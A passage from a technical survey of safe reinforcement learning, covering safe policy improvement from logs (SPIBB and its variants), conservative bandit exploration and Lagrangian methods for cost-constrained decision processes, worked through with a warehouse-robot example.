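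The problem is NP-hard, which means that nobody knows an efficient general algorithm and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. Even finding the worst model for a single given policy is NP-hard, because the same transition probabilities must be bad for the new policy and good for the baseline, and the two policies may share many states.

Petrik and colleagues propose an approximation that treats the transitions under the baseline's own actions as known exactly. This makes the baseline's return a constant and leaves a standard problem that a computer can solve quickly. In a battery-trading simulation where only the movements between ten price levels were uncertain, the approximation gave the best policy in most cases, although the averages come from only five runs. Laroche and colleagues object that if the baseline takes every action at least some of the time, the approximation treats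 the whole model as exact and provides no protection.

### Copying the baseline where the log is thin

Laroche and colleagues' own method, SPIBB (safe policy improvement with baseline bootstrapping), is much simpler. The user chooses a threshold $N_\wedge$, and if a state-action pair appears fewer than $N_\wedge$ times in the log, the new policy copies the baseline's probability for it. The remaining probability in each state goes to the well-sampled action with the highest value in the estimated model. The algorithm then recomputes the values under the new policy and repeats until the policy stops changing.

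With $N_\wedge = 20$, one junction might look like this:

| Turning | Baseline probability | Visits in log | Estimated return | SPIBB probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 0.60 | 60 | 0.70 | 0 |
| Straight on | 0.35 | 33 | 0.74 | 0.95 |
| Right | 0.05 | 7 | 0.90 | 0.05 |

An ordinary algorithm would always turn right, based on seven trips. SPIBB keeps the probability of turning right at one in twenty and otherwise takes the better of the two turns it has good data on.

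Laroche and colleagues tested SPIBB on a grid of 25 squares with four actions, where the agent moves in the intended direction 75% of the time. The baseline had a return of 0.4 and the best possible policy 0.6. They generated 100,000 logs and measured both the overall average and the average of the worst 1% of results. The ordinary algorithm improved on the baseline on average but sometimes produced catastrophic policies, even from very large logs, because the baseline took some actions so rarely that the log held only one or two examples of them. SPIBB stayed at or above the baseline even in the worst 1%, except that it fell slightly below with low thresholds and logs of only ten trips.

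How much SPIBB helps depends on the baseline. On randomly generated problems with a very good baseline, every competing method did badly in its worst runs. With a poor, highly random baseline, almost any change was an improvement, and SPIBB was too conservative on small datasets.

### The distance between proof and practice

SPIBB's theorem states that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the new policy $\pi$ satisfies $J(\pi)\ge J(\pi_b)-\zeta$ with

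$$\zeta = \frac{4V_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{2}{N_\wedge}\ln\frac{2SA\,2^S}{\delta}}\;-\;\big(\hat J(\pi)-\hat J(\pi_b)\big).$$

Here $V_{\max}$ is the largest possible size of the return, $\gamma$ is the discount factor, and $\hat J$ is the return in the estimated model. The first term covers the possible error in the model, and the bracket is the improvement that the model predicts. Since nobody knows the predicted improvement in advance, a user who wants to choose $N_\wedge$ beforehand has to set it to zero, which gives

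$$N_\wedge = \frac{32\,V_{\max}^2}{\zeta^2(1-\gamma)^2}\,\ln\frac{2SA\,2^S}{\delta}.$$

For the grid, $S=25$, $A=4$, $\gamma=0.95$ and $V_{\max}=1$. With $\zeta=0.1$ and $\delta=0.1$, the fraction is 1.28 million and the logarithm is 24.9, so the algorithm may depart from the baseline only at pairs with about 31.9 million visits. The thresholds in the grid experiments were between about 5 and 20. The first formula shows what the theorem guarantees for such values:

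| Threshold $N_\wedge$ | Loss $\zeta$ that the theorem permits, before any predicted improvement |
|---|---|
| 5 | 253 |
| 20 | 126 |
| 1,000 | 17.9 |
| 2 million | 0.40 |
| 31.9 million | 0.10 |

Returns on this grid lie between 0 and 1, and the baseline earns 0.4, so a new policy can do at most 0.4 worse. The theorem's model-error term allows that entire loss when the threshold is below about two million visits. The experiments are good evidence that copying the baseline prevents disasters, but they don't test the theorem, because it guarantees almost nothing at thresholds of 5 or 20.

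Part of the gap comes from a crude step in the proof. The factor $2^S$ allows for every action leading to any subset of the states, and it accounts for 17.3 of the 24.9 in the logarithm. In *More for Less*, Wienhöft, Suilen and colleagues (2023) remove this factor by rewriting each transition as a chain of yes-or-no steps, first whether the agent moves to the first square, then, if not, whether it moves to the second, and so on. Only the proof uses this rewriting, so the algorithm stays the same. The change reduces the requirement for the grid to 17.4 million visits, and a further refinement reduces it again. On problems with 100 states, the algorithm still needs over 10 million visits per pair, which the researchers call infeasible in practice.

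In practice, users tune $N_\wedge$. A researcher with a simulator can try several values and see which ones are safe, but the warehouse owner can't, because that would risk running a bad policy. It would be sensible to pick a cautious threshold and then test the finished policy on held-out trips.

Larger problems need a further approximation, because an agent with continuous positions and speeds never visits exactly the same state twice. For a simulated helicopter, Laroche and colleagues trained a neural network and replaced visit counts with a measure of how many logged states were nearby. No theorem covers this version, but with a threshold of 8 or more, the network improved on the baseline even in the worst 10% of 300 runs. A network trained without SPIBB performed much worse than the baseline.

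### Smaller changes on less data

SPIBB's threshold is all or nothing: 19 visits permit no change and 20 permit a complete one. Nadjahi, Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2019), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping*, give each state an error budget $\epsilon$ instead:

$$\sum_a e(s,a)\,\big|\pi(a\mid s)-\pi_b(a\mid s)\big| \le \epsilon.$$

Since $e$ is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of visits, moving probability to an action with 4 visits uses five times as much of the budget as moving the same amount of probability to one with 100. This soft version did better than SPIBB in the reported experiments, both on average and in the worst runs.

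However, its main proof of safety fails because it assumes that the uncertainty at the next step is, on average, less than $1/\gamma$ times the uncertainty at the current one. In *Safe Policy Improvement Approaches and their Limitations*, Scholl, Dietrich and colleagues (2022) give a simple counterexample in which a state leads to $n$ others with equal probability. The visits split $n$ ways, so the average uncertainty grows by a factor of at least $\sqrt n$. For any discount factor $\gamma$ above about 0.71, two successor states are enough to violate the assumption. On the random problems from the original experiments, Scholl and colleagues found no case in which the assumption held with $\gamma$ above 0.6.

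They repair the method by also requiring the new policy, in every state, to favour actions that did at least as well on average in the log. The loss is then at most $\epsilon\, G_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$, where $G_{\max}$ bounds the size of the return, provided the logged returns for each pair are independent. The repaired proof uses a smaller error function, without the factor $2^S$. On the grid, with the same $\zeta$ and $\delta$ as before, switching completely from one action to another would take about 2.4 million visits to each, while shifting one percentage point of probability would take only about 240. A real log could therefore support small changes, though they bring correspondingly small gains.

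Scholl and colleagues also tested a version that counts a change against the budget only when it makes an uncertain action more likely. This version has no proof of safety, but it performed best of the SPIBB methods they tried. Laroche and colleagues had seen the same pattern with a variant of SPIBB that can reduce the probability of a rarely seen action but not increase it.

Like importance sampling, all of these methods need the baseline's probabilities. If nobody recorded them, the engineer can estimate them from how often each action follows each state in the log. Simão, Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2019), in *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy*, prove that this adds

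$$\frac{2R_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{3SA+4\ln(1/\delta')}{2N}}$$

to the tolerated loss and $2\delta'$ to the failure probability, where $R_{\max}$ is the largest reward and $N$ is the number of logged trips. In their experiments the estimated baseline worked nearly as well as the true one. The proof is again far more demanding: on the grid, with $\delta'=0.05$, keeping the extra loss to 0.1 takes about 25 million trips.

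### Using what the designer already knows

Knowledge about the environment can replace some of the missing data. If the robot's wheels slip with the same probability on every stretch of painted floor, a slip on one stretch is evidence about all of them. Engelen, Pérez and Suilen (2025), in *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure*, ask the designer to mark which transitions share unknown probabilities, and then pool the visits to those transitions. Without using any data, they also remove every action whose best possible outcome is worse than what the agent can guarantee by acting differently.

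With a threshold of 200, pooling reduced the amount of data needed by more than two orders of magnitude on a grid world and on a 20-round game of rock-paper-scissors against a biased opponent. But in three of the five test problems, the worst runs fell further below the baseline than with plain SPIBB, because one wrong estimate now affects many states at once. Engelen and colleagues point out that these losses are within the permitted $\zeta$. However, $\zeta$ was about 41 for rock-paper-scissors, which is too large to be a useful limit. If each round is worth one point either way, going from winning every round to losing every round would lower the score by only 40.

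Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026), in *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, address a different weakness. SPIBB falls back on the baseline, so if the baseline is dangerous in some rarely visited state, the new policy is equally dangerous there. They add a shield, a component that rules out unsafe actions. This shield restricts the policy before anyone runs it, unlike the shields in a later section, which act while an agent is learning online. The designer must supply a list of unsafe states, a list of target states and a map of which transitions are possible. From the log, the algorithm computes an interval for the probability of each transition. For each action, it then computes the worst-case probability that the agent enters an unsafe state before reaching a target or never reaches one, assuming the safest choices afterwards. The shield forbids actions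 for which this probability is at least a threshold $\theta$, in both the baseline and the new policy.

In 1,000 runs on each of four test problems, shielding helped most when data were scarce. On the largest problem, a simplified Pacman game with 118,000 states, the worst 1% of shielded runs had a better average than the full set of unshielded runs, for every size of log. On a frozen lake with holes in the ice, policies learned from small logs almost never fell in, but they never reached the goal either. The comparison somewhat favours the shield, because plain SPIBB doesn't receive the map or the list of unsafe states.

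For a "safe policy", the proof guarantees only that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the agent can still keep its risk within $\theta$ after each permitted action if it chooses the safest actions from then on. The learned policy may instead take another risky action at the next step. Three of the four experiments used $\theta = 0.2$. At that threshold, the shield could permit ten actions in a row that each carry a 20% risk, which would end in an unsafe state 89% of the time. If no action meets the threshold, the algorithm permits the least risky ones, and the guarantee no longer holds.

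### Repeated rounds

The owner will want to run the new policy, collect another log and improve again. As with repeated tests, the failure probabilities add up over the rounds. The tolerated losses also add up if each policy is only compared with the previous one. On the grid, with $\zeta = 0.1$, the total loss allowed over five rounds is 0.5, which is more than the baseline's return.

Dividing $\delta$ by ten to cover ten rounds raises the threshold by only 9%, but also dividing $\zeta$ by ten multiplies the threshold by another hundred, to about 3.5 billion visits. Comparing every round with the original baseline, as Hamm and Zhang did with prompts, would keep the losses from adding up.

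More rounds don't necessarily bring more knowledge. In the junction example, the robot still turns right one time in twenty, so the count for that turning keeps rising and will eventually pass 20. But the variant that can only reduce the probability of rare actions may set it to zero after a few unlucky trips, and then later logs will contain no new data to correct the mistake. Laroche and colleagues note that this variant's good results may not hold over repeated rounds, because it may be better to keep exploring.

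Even plain SPIBB explores only as much as the baseline did. At a junction the robot passes a thousand times a day, an action the baseline takes 1% of the time reaches a threshold of 20 in two days, but would take about 8,700 years to reach a threshold of 31.9 million. The baseline never takes the shortcut between the racks, and SPIBB copies that zero probability in every round, so neither more rounds nor a longer log would provide data on it.

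## Exploring on a budget earned by the baseline

Logs of the established route contain no data on what happens between the racks, so the robot has to drive there to find out. Conservative exploration lets it do so while keeping the cumulative guarantee from the first section, that the total expected return never falls below $(1-\alpha)$ times the baseline's. The robot builds up a surplus on the baseline route and uses it for experiments. Each baseline trip adds 0.07 to the surplus, so nine trips are enough to cover one trial that might return nothing and so reduce the surplus by 0.63.

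### Checking each experiment against the worst case

Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016), in *Conservative Bandits*, introduced this method for the multi-armed bandit, a problem with no changing state. In each round the learner picks one of several options and sees the reward of that option only. Their example is a fictional company that wants to try new website designs but can never afford to fall more than 10% below its current revenue. If $\mu_0$ is the expected reward of the baseline and $\mu_{I_s}$ that of the option chosen in round $s$, the budget after $t$ rounds is

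$$Z_t = \sum_{s=1}^{t}\mu_{I_s} - (1-\alpha)\,t\,\mu_0,$$

and it must never become negative.

The learner doesn't know what the new options are worth, so it cannot compute $Z_t$ exactly. The algorithm, Conservative UCB, uses confidence bounds instead. In each round it takes three steps:

1. Propose the option with the highest upper confidence bound, as an ordinary optimistic algorithm would.
2. Compute what the budget would be after this choice if every new option were worth only its lower confidence bound.
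3. Choose the proposed option if that budget is at least zero. Otherwise choose the baseline.

The first trial of the shortcut costs the full 0.63 because the robot has no data on it. Later trials cost less, since data raise the lower bound, and the algorithm applies the new bound to past trials as well. Suppose one shortcut trip in ten ends in a collision, so that the shortcut earns 0.81 on average, and suppose the observed average matches this throughout. With Hoeffding's inequality, and $\delta = 0.05$ divided among 10,000 possible checks, the robot needs the following:

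| Shortcut trips so far | Lower bound on the shortcut's return | Total baseline trips needed before the next one |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 9 |
| 9 | 0 | 90 |
| 20 | 0.26 | 112 |
| 45 | 0.44 | 124 |
| 100 | 0.56 | 97 |
| 189 | 0.63 | 0 |

The requirement peaks at 124 baseline trips. Once the robot has made that many, it can take the shortcut on every trip.

A bad shortcut does more harm. If four trips in ten end in a collision, the shortcut returns 0.54 on average, and the robot takes it 239 times before the upper confidence bound falls below 0.70. Those trials require 854 baseline trips and cause about 96 collisions. The average return over all 1,093 trips is about 0.67, so the promise still holds.

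The calculation assumes the owner knows the baseline's return. If not, the algorithm has to use an upper bound for what the baseline would have earned, which makes the check stricter. Wu and colleagues prove that this hardly changes the regret bound. They also suggest that when the check fails, the algorithm should fall back on the option with the highest lower bound, which may by then be better than the baseline. In theory this gains at most a constant factor.

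*Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits* (Kazerouni, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2016) extends the method to options described by features, such as a route's length and the width of its narrowest gap. The expected reward is a weighted sum of the features, with unknown weights $\theta$. The algorithm keeps a set of plausible weights and runs an optimistic choice only if the promise would hold for the worst weights in the set. Trips through one gap then provide information about other gaps. Baseline trips provide much less because the baseline's features cover only some of the possible combinations, so the owner can know precisely what the established route earns and still know little about $\theta$.

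Kazerouni and colleagues simulated this algorithm with 100 options, using the tenth best as the baseline. The promise held in all of the first 1,000 rounds for every $\alpha$ they tried. Without the check, it was broken in many rounds, especially when $\alpha$ was small. The simulated rewards were weighted sums of the features, as the algorithm assumes, so the experiment does not show what happens when that assumption is wrong.

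### When actions change the state

Choosing the baseline always adds to the budget in a bandit, but it may not in a decision process, because earlier experiments affect the state in which the baseline starts. If an experiment leaves the robot at the far end of the warehouse with a low battery, the robot will earn less than usual on the established route until it has recovered.

This is why Garcelon and colleagues had to define the guarantee in terms of the expected returns of the policies already executed. They rejected two alternatives that get worse with time. A guarantee about the rewards actually collected would need extra slack for bad luck, of order $\sqrt t$ after $t$ steps, so it would become looser over time. A guarantee about the average over all possible runs would require the learner to estimate that average by replaying its own learning process in an estimated model, and the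 error would grow with $t$.

The algorithm maintains a set of models that are consistent with the data. It finds the policy with the highest return in the most favourable model, then evaluates that policy in the least favourable one. If a pessimistic estimate of the total return over all policies so far, including the new one, stays above the floor, the robot runs the new policy. Otherwise it runs the baseline. Data from baseline trips also improve the model.

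When the robot works without a break, the check must also allow for what it may lose each time it changes policy and starts from an unfavorable state. The proof assumes that every policy eventually reaches every state, so the robot can recover from any mistake. Even so, the number of steps for which the learner may have to follow the baseline can grow in proportion to $\sqrt T$ over $T$ steps. When each trip is a separate episode from the same starting point, the condition reduces to the bandit version and the number of baseline episodes grows only logarithmically.

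Garcelon and colleagues tested the continuous version on a stock-control problem with room for six items. The baseline earned 0.565 per step and the best policy 0.603. Over the first 15,000 steps, the conservative algorithm never violated the constraint, while the unconstrained one often did when $\alpha$ was small. In these runs, the algorithm re-evaluated its old policies with the latest model. This gives a better estimate of the budget, but the regret proof does not cover it.

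A model of this kind is practical only for small problems. Daoudi and colleagues instead check the budget with importance sampling. They reweight all past episodes to get a lower bound on the return of each policy used so far and of the proposed one, and they cap the weights to limit their variance. The method works with continuous positions and speeds, but the learner has to store every episode.

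### What caution costs

Wu and colleagues compare Conservative UCB with a simpler plan, BudgetFirst, which runs only the baseline until the surplus covers the largest loss that free exploration could cause over the whole period. In the first section's example, the robot had a regret bound of $\sqrt{K}$ over $K$ trips. Over 10,000 trips it could lose 100, so BudgetFirst needs $100/0.07 \approx 1{,}429$ baseline trips. For a million trips it needs 14,286. BudgetFirst's regret bound is therefore the ordinary bound multiplied by a factor of order $1/(\alpha\mu_0)$.

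With Conservative UCB, caution adds to the regret instead of multiplying it. For $m$ new options and $n$ rounds the regret is at most of order

$$\sqrt{nmL} + \frac{mL}{\alpha\mu_0},$$

where $L$ is a logarithmic factor. In the linear setting, Kazerouni and colleagues prove that the added term does not grow with time at all.

Yang, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *A Reduction-Based Framework for Conservative Bandits and Reinforcement Learning*, showed that the simple plan is much better than this comparison suggests. Let $\Delta_0$ be the difference between the best policy's expected return and the baseline's. The floor is then $\alpha\mu_0+\Delta_0$ below the best return. If an exploring algorithm has regret of at most $C\sqrt t$ after $t$ trips, its total shortfall below the floor is at most

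$$C\sqrt t - (\alpha\mu_0+\Delta_0)\,t.$$

This rises at first and then falls, because an algorithm that is learning soon earns more than the floor requires. The maximum is $C^2/\big(4(\alpha\mu_0+\Delta_0)\big)$. Each baseline trip contributes $\alpha\mu_0$, so the number of baseline trips needed is

$$N_0 = \frac{C^2}{4\,\alpha\mu_0\,(\alpha\mu_0+\Delta_0)},$$

however long the robot goes on working. If the best route earns 0.90 and $C=1$, then 14 baseline trips are enough. BudgetFirst required 1,429 only because its budget covered the loss at the end of the period without counting what the robot would earn above the floor along the way.

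The simple plan requires knowledge of $\Delta_0$, which the owner rarely has. Without it, the learner can check a lower confidence bound before each episode, as above, and Yang and colleagues prove that the regret is still of the same order. For a decision process with $S$ states, $A$ actions and $H$ steps per episode, $C^2$ is of order $H^3SA$, and the regret over $K$ episodes is at most of order

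$$\sqrt{H^3SAK} \;+\; \frac{H^3SA\,\Delta_0}{\alpha\mu_0\,(\alpha\mu_0+\Delta_0)},$$

apart from logarithmic factors. The first term is the ordinary cost of learning, which any algorithm has to pay in the worst case. The second is the price of caution: the number of baseline episodes times the reward lost in each. It is zero if the baseline is already optimal, and it grows as $\alpha$ shrinks. The corresponding term in Garcelon and colleagues' bound is larger by a factor of $H^2S$, or 10,000 for a grid of 25 squares and 20 steps.

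No algorithm can do better than this in the worst case, except for logarithmic factors. In the hardest environments, the exploratory episodes of *any* learner lose at least order $C\sqrt t$. If a learner runs the baseline far fewer than $N_0$ times, this loss at some point exceeds the surplus, and the learner breaks the promise. A learner that keeps the promise must therefore run the baseline about $N_0$ times and lose $\Delta_0$ each time.

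On the grid of 25 squares, with four actions, 20 steps and returns rescaled between 0 and 1, $C^2$ is about 2,000. If the best route has a return of 0.90 and the tolerated loss is 10%, $N_0$ is about 26,000 trips, or nearly four weeks at a thousand trips a day. Reducing the tolerated loss to 1% raises $N_0$ to about 345,000 trips, or nearly a year. These figures leave out constants and logarithms and describe the worst case. A real warehouse might need far fewer trips, but a smaller tolerance would have the same effect.

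Wu and colleagues prove that requiring the promise to hold only at the end of the period, rather than throughout, improves the worst-case regret by at most a logarithmic factor. In their experiment with five options, however, an algorithm with only a final target had much more freedom to explore early and achieved lower regret, but it fell below the floor in the early rounds.

All of these bounds assume that the expected rewards stay the same. If they can change arbitrarily from round to round, the bound that Wu and colleagues prove on the reward their algorithm loses to caution grows with $1/(\alpha\mu_0)^2$ instead of $1/(\alpha\mu_0)$. For the robot, that factor is 204 instead of 14. They leave open whether a better algorithm could avoid this.

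### A floor under every episode

After 900 baseline trips, a cumulative budget would allow the robot 100 worthless trips in a row. The guarantee of Li and colleagues instead applies to each episode, with a floor $\gamma$ of 0.63 for the robot, so the learner cannot carry a surplus from one episode to the next. It can still use the margin within each episode, $\kappa = J(\pi_b)-\gamma$.

StepMix starts by computing an optimistic policy from the data. For every $h$ from 0 to $H$, it then constructs a candidate policy that follows the baseline for the first $h$ steps and the optimistic policy after that. It computes a lower confidence bound on each candidate's return and finds the smallest $h$ for which the bound is at least $\gamma$. If $h=0$, the robot can run the optimistic policy from the start. If no candidate passes, the robot runs the baseline.

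In all other cases StepMix mixes two neighbouring candidates. Suppose the lower bound is 0.66 when the robot follows the baseline for four steps, but only 0.54 when it follows the baseline for three. The two candidates differ only in the fourth step. There the robot takes the optimistic action with probability

$$\rho = \frac{0.66-0.63}{0.66-0.54} = 0.25,$$

which brings the lower bound for the mixture to exactly 0.63. As data accumulate and the bounds rise, the robot can leave the baseline earlier in the trip.

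EpsMix, a simpler variant, randomizes once at the start of the episode and then runs either the optimistic policy or the baseline throughout. If the shortcut's lower bound is 0 and the baseline's is 0.70, the robot may take the shortcut with probability 0.10, since $0.90\times0.70 = 0.63$, which is the floor. This is the same rate as for the first trial under the cumulative budget. The per-episode guarantee holds only on average over the random choice, so once the robot has chosen the shortcut, the expected return of that trip may be far below the floor. StepMix has much the same limitation if the shortcut depends on a single turn, because the robot still takes that turn one time in ten. Unlike the cumulative version, however, the per-episode guarantee does prevent a planned series of bad trips.

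*Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints* (2026) uses a similar random choice between an exploratory policy and a baseline for problems with cost limits, which the next section covers.

With probability at least $1-\delta$, StepMix keeps every episode above the floor and has regret of at most order

$$\sqrt{H^3SAK} + H^3S^2A + H^3SA\,\Delta_0\Big(\frac{1}{\kappa^2}+\frac{S}{\kappa}\Big),$$

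again apart from logarithms. The first term matches the best possible rate without any promise. The second doesn't depend on the floor. The third is the price of caution, and as before it is added once and grows as the tolerance $\kappa$ shrinks. Earlier algorithms for general cost limits had regret bounds in which $1/\kappa$ multiplies the leading term.

Li and colleagues overstate their result when they call it near-optimal. They say the added term matches the lower bound of Yang and colleagues up to a constant, but their comparison omits the part with $S/\kappa$. On the 25-square grid, with a reward of up to 1 per step and returns of up to 20, $\kappa$ is 1.4 and $\Delta_0$ is 4. The omitted part is then 35 times as large as the part with $1/\kappa^2$, and the whole added term is about 140 times the lower bound. The leading term does match, but this matters only after a very large number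 of episodes. Nobody has shown whether the gap comes from the stricter guarantee or from the proof.

The experiments are small. On a random problem with five states, five actions and three steps, StepMix and EpsMix both reached the optimal policy without falling below the floor in ten trials, and EpsMix was slightly faster. An unconstrained algorithm also reached the optimal policy, but fell below the floor in early episodes. On an even smaller problem, Li and colleagues compared their algorithms with DOPE and OptPess-LP, which were designed for general cost limits. DOPE left the baseline sooner but had much higher regret. OptPess-LP never left the baseline during the experiment, so it was safe but did not improve.

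If the owner has a log but no written baseline policy, Li and colleagues extract a policy from the log and pass it to StepMix. The extracted policy may be worse than the one that produced the log, so they reserve half of the margin in the proof to cover the possible loss. The proof requires on the order of $H^5SA/\bar\kappa^2$ logged episodes, where $\bar\kappa$ is the remaining half. For the grid, that is about 650 million trips. In their experiments on the problem with five states and three steps, 5,000 to 8,000 logged episodes were enough.

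*Multi-Task Representation Learning for Conservative Linear Bandits* (2026) uses the linear setting of Kazerouni and colleagues, and it also does not let the learner save budget from earlier rounds. The expected reward must be at least $(1-\alpha)$ times the baseline's in every round. One way to explore under this rule is to vary the baseline action slightly, because a small change in the features can change the expected reward only slightly. This would let the robot try a slightly different speed, but not easily test a route between the racks.

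### Preferences and tighter promises

In a dueling bandit, the learner presents two options in each round and finds out which one a person prefers, instead of receiving a numerical reward. *Conservative Dueling Bandits* (2026) adds a baseline guarantee to two algorithms for this problem and measures a safety ratio, the total value of the options shown divided by what the baseline would have provided. The guarantee holds as long as the ratio is at least $1-\alpha$.

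In one experiment, the ratio for the conservative version of MaxInP never fell below 0.991. Its regret was 1.39 times that of the ordinary version, while showing only the baseline led to 3.5 times the regret of the conservative version. In another, ordinary BT-IGW started with a ratio of 0.862 and stayed below the required level for about 190 rounds. The conservative version's ratio stayed at or above 1.014, and its regret was 2.69 times that of the ordinary version. The researchers tuned the width of the confidence bounds on separate simulated runs to minimize regret while still meeting the promise, so these figures reflect well-tuned settings rather than those a proof would require.

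The safety ratio also counts only the better option in each pair. A learner that always shows the baseline next to something untried therefore meets the promise automatically, however bad the untried option is. This is reasonable if people ignore the worse option, as they might with two film recommendations, but the ratio would be a poor measure of safety if seeing or using the worse option could do harm.

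*Three Worlds for the Price of a Logarithm* (2026) tightens the promise for problems in which the learner selects several items at once and observes the result for each. A $(1-\alpha)$ promise lets the total loss grow in proportion to the number of trips, so the robot may fall 700 behind the baseline over 10,000 trips and 7,000 behind over 100,000. *Three Worlds* instead limits the expected total loss to an amount that grows logarithmically, so ten times as many trips would raise the limit by only about a quarter. However, the method needs a baseline that selects each item at least some of the time, so that the baseline's rounds provide data on every item. The warehouse baseline does not meet this condition because it never takes the shortcut.

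## Cost limits in constrained decision processes: from average to zero violation

A constrained decision process limits collisions directly instead of discouraging them through the robot's earnings. In the first section's example, the limit was 0.01 expected collisions per trip. The established route earns 0.70 with a collision rate of 0.002, and suppose again that the shortcut earns 0.81 with a collision rate of 0.10. The best policy within the limit takes the shortcut at random on about 8% of trips. This raises the expected collisions per trip to the limit and earns 0.709 on average. Although the robot would never need to randomize without a limit, Efroni, Mannor and Pirotta (2020) point out in *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs* that the best policy under one may have to.

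### A price that adjusts itself

Most practical algorithms for this problem use the Lagrangian method, which turns the limit into a price. The agent maximizes

$$L(\pi,\lambda) = J(\pi) - \lambda\,\big(J_c(\pi) - d\big), \qquad \lambda \ge 0,$$

where the multiplier $\lambda$ is the price of one unit of cost. After each round, the algorithm updates the price:

$$\lambda_{k+1} = \max\big\{0,\; \lambda_k + \eta\,\big(J_c(\pi_k) - d\big)\big\}.$$

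The Lagrange multiplier rises while the policy exceeds the cost limit and falls while the policy is within it, at a rate set by the step size $\eta$. The designer therefore doesn't have to choose a collision penalty in advance.

Suppose the robot already knows all the rates, always picks the best route at the current price, and uses $\eta = 1$. The two routes are equally good at a price of $0.11/0.098 \approx 1.122$. The price starts at zero, so the robot takes the shortcut, which adds 0.09 to the price each trip. After 13 trips the price is 1.17 and the robot switches to the established route. Each trip there lowers the price by 0.008, so six trips later the robot tries the shortcut again. From then on it takes the shortcut about once in twelve trips, which is the right proportion. But its policy for each trip is either to always take the shortcut, at ten times the permitted cost, or to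 never take it. No price makes the robot settle on the 8% mixture, because at any price except 1.122 one of the routes is strictly better.

An algorithm that changes its policy gradually also swings back and forth. The multiplier adds up past violations, so it is still high when the cost returns to the limit, and it makes the policy more cautious than necessary. The multiplier then falls until the policy exceeds the limit again. In simulations in *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* (Müller, Alatur and colleagues, 2024), a larger step size made these swings faster but no smaller.

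*Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) updates the multiplier with a PID controller, a method from control engineering. The controller combines the current error (proportional), the sum of past errors (integral) and the rate of change (derivative), whereas the ordinary update uses only the sum. If the collision rate rises from 0.004 to 0.008, still under the limit of 0.01, the ordinary update lowers the multiplier, while a derivative term raises it. A proportional term raises the multiplier during a violation and vanishes as soon as the cost is back at the limit, which reduces the overshoot. The swings become smaller, but the controller still reacts only to costs that the agent has already incurred.

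The theoretical case for Lagrangian methods is that constrained decision processes have no duality gap, as Paternain and colleagues proved in 2019. This means that

$$\max_\pi \min_{\lambda\ge0} L(\pi,\lambda) = \min_{\lambda\ge0}\max_\pi L(\pi,\lambda),$$

so searching for the right price loses nothing compared with searching directly for the best feasible policy. For the robot, both sides equal 0.709. But the theorem compares two optimal values and does not restrict the policies an algorithm runs on the way to them. Even at the perfect price, "always take the shortcut" has a Lagrangian value of 0.709, the same as the best feasible policy, so an agent that maximizes $L$ could choose either.

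### How errors cancel

As the first section explained, a total violation can look small merely because safe episodes offset unsafe ones. Suppose the limit is 1 and a learner alternates between a policy with expected cost 0.5 and one with expected cost 1.5. Over an even number $K$ of episodes, the signed sum, which allows offsetting, and the cumulative violation, which does not, are

$$\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big(J_c(\pi_k)-d\big) = 0, \qquad \sum_{k=1}^{K}\max\big\{0,\,J_c(\pi_k)-d\big\} = 0.25\,K.$$

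A bound on the signed sum can therefore hold for a learner that is unsafe half the time.

A single policy that chooses between the same two behaviours by coin flip before each episode has an expected cost of exactly 1, so it counts as feasible, even though it does as much harm in the long run as the alternating learner. If each episode treats one patient, this policy exposes every patient to the same acceptable risk, while the alternating learner exposes every second patient to a risk above the limit. A learner's swings can also last for thousands of episodes. *Near-Constant Strong Violation and Last-Iterate Convergence for Online CMDPs* (Zuo, Wang and He, 2026) mentions power grids, where violations cause cumulative thermal and mechanical stress, and automated anaesthesia, where a few severe violations may do irreversible harm.

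Efroni and colleagues analysed four optimistic learning algorithms. For the two that solve a linear program in each episode, they proved that the cumulative violation grows at most in proportion to $\sqrt K$. For the two Lagrangian algorithms, they could prove this only for the signed sum. They believed the difference came from the optimization method, not from a weakness in their proof, and left open whether a Lagrangian method could do better.

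Müller, Ramponi and colleagues (2023), in *Cancellation-Free Regret Bounds for Lagrangian Approaches in Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, gave one answer, a modified Lagrangian method with a $\sqrt K$ bound on the cumulative violation. It requires much more computation per episode than ordinary primal-dual methods, which make one small change to the policy and one to the price. The 2024 paper by Müller and colleagues keeps those cheap updates and damps the swings with two extra terms. The first is a small reward for randomness, with weight $\tau$, which makes the policy respond smoothly to the price. With $\tau = 0.01$, for instance, the robot would take the shortcut on 8% of trips at a price of about 1.37, instead of jumping between never and always. The second makes the price decay:

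$$\lambda_{k+1} = \max\big\{0,\;(1-\eta\tau)\lambda_k + \eta\,(J_c(\pi_k)-d)\big\}.$$

Because of the decay, the multiplier $\lambda_k$ stays constant only if $J_c(\pi_k) - d = \tau\lambda_k$, so a constant positive multiplier requires a small constant violation. To make the violation vanish, $\tau$ has to shrink as the planned number of episodes grows, which weakens the damping and slows learning. The proved bound on both lost reward and cumulative violation is of order $K^{0.93}$, so halving the bound on average violation per episode takes more than 16,000 times as many episodes.

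The method did better in simulation, on a small random problem whose reward conflicted with the constraint. The ordinary primal-dual algorithm kept breaking the limit throughout the simulation, while the damped version settled. The ordinary algorithm looked better on the signed sum, so using that measure to compare them would have led to the wrong choice. Müller and colleagues tuned the settings by hand because the values from their proof would have needed very many episodes to show a benefit.

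Zuo and colleagues' algorithm, FlexDOME, adds a safety margin that starts large and shrinks as data accumulate. Earlier proofs with such margins only required the *sum* of the margins to exceed the sum of the errors, which again allowed errors to cancel. FlexDOME shrinks the margin slowly enough to match the error bound episode by episode, so its cumulative violation stays constant apart from logarithmic factors. In exchange, lost reward grows as $K^{5/6}$, so halving the average loss takes 64 times as many episodes. FlexDOME also starts with no penalty on collisions and a policy that chooses every action with equal probability, so a warehouse robot would drive at random on its first trip.

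### Room to explore around a safe policy

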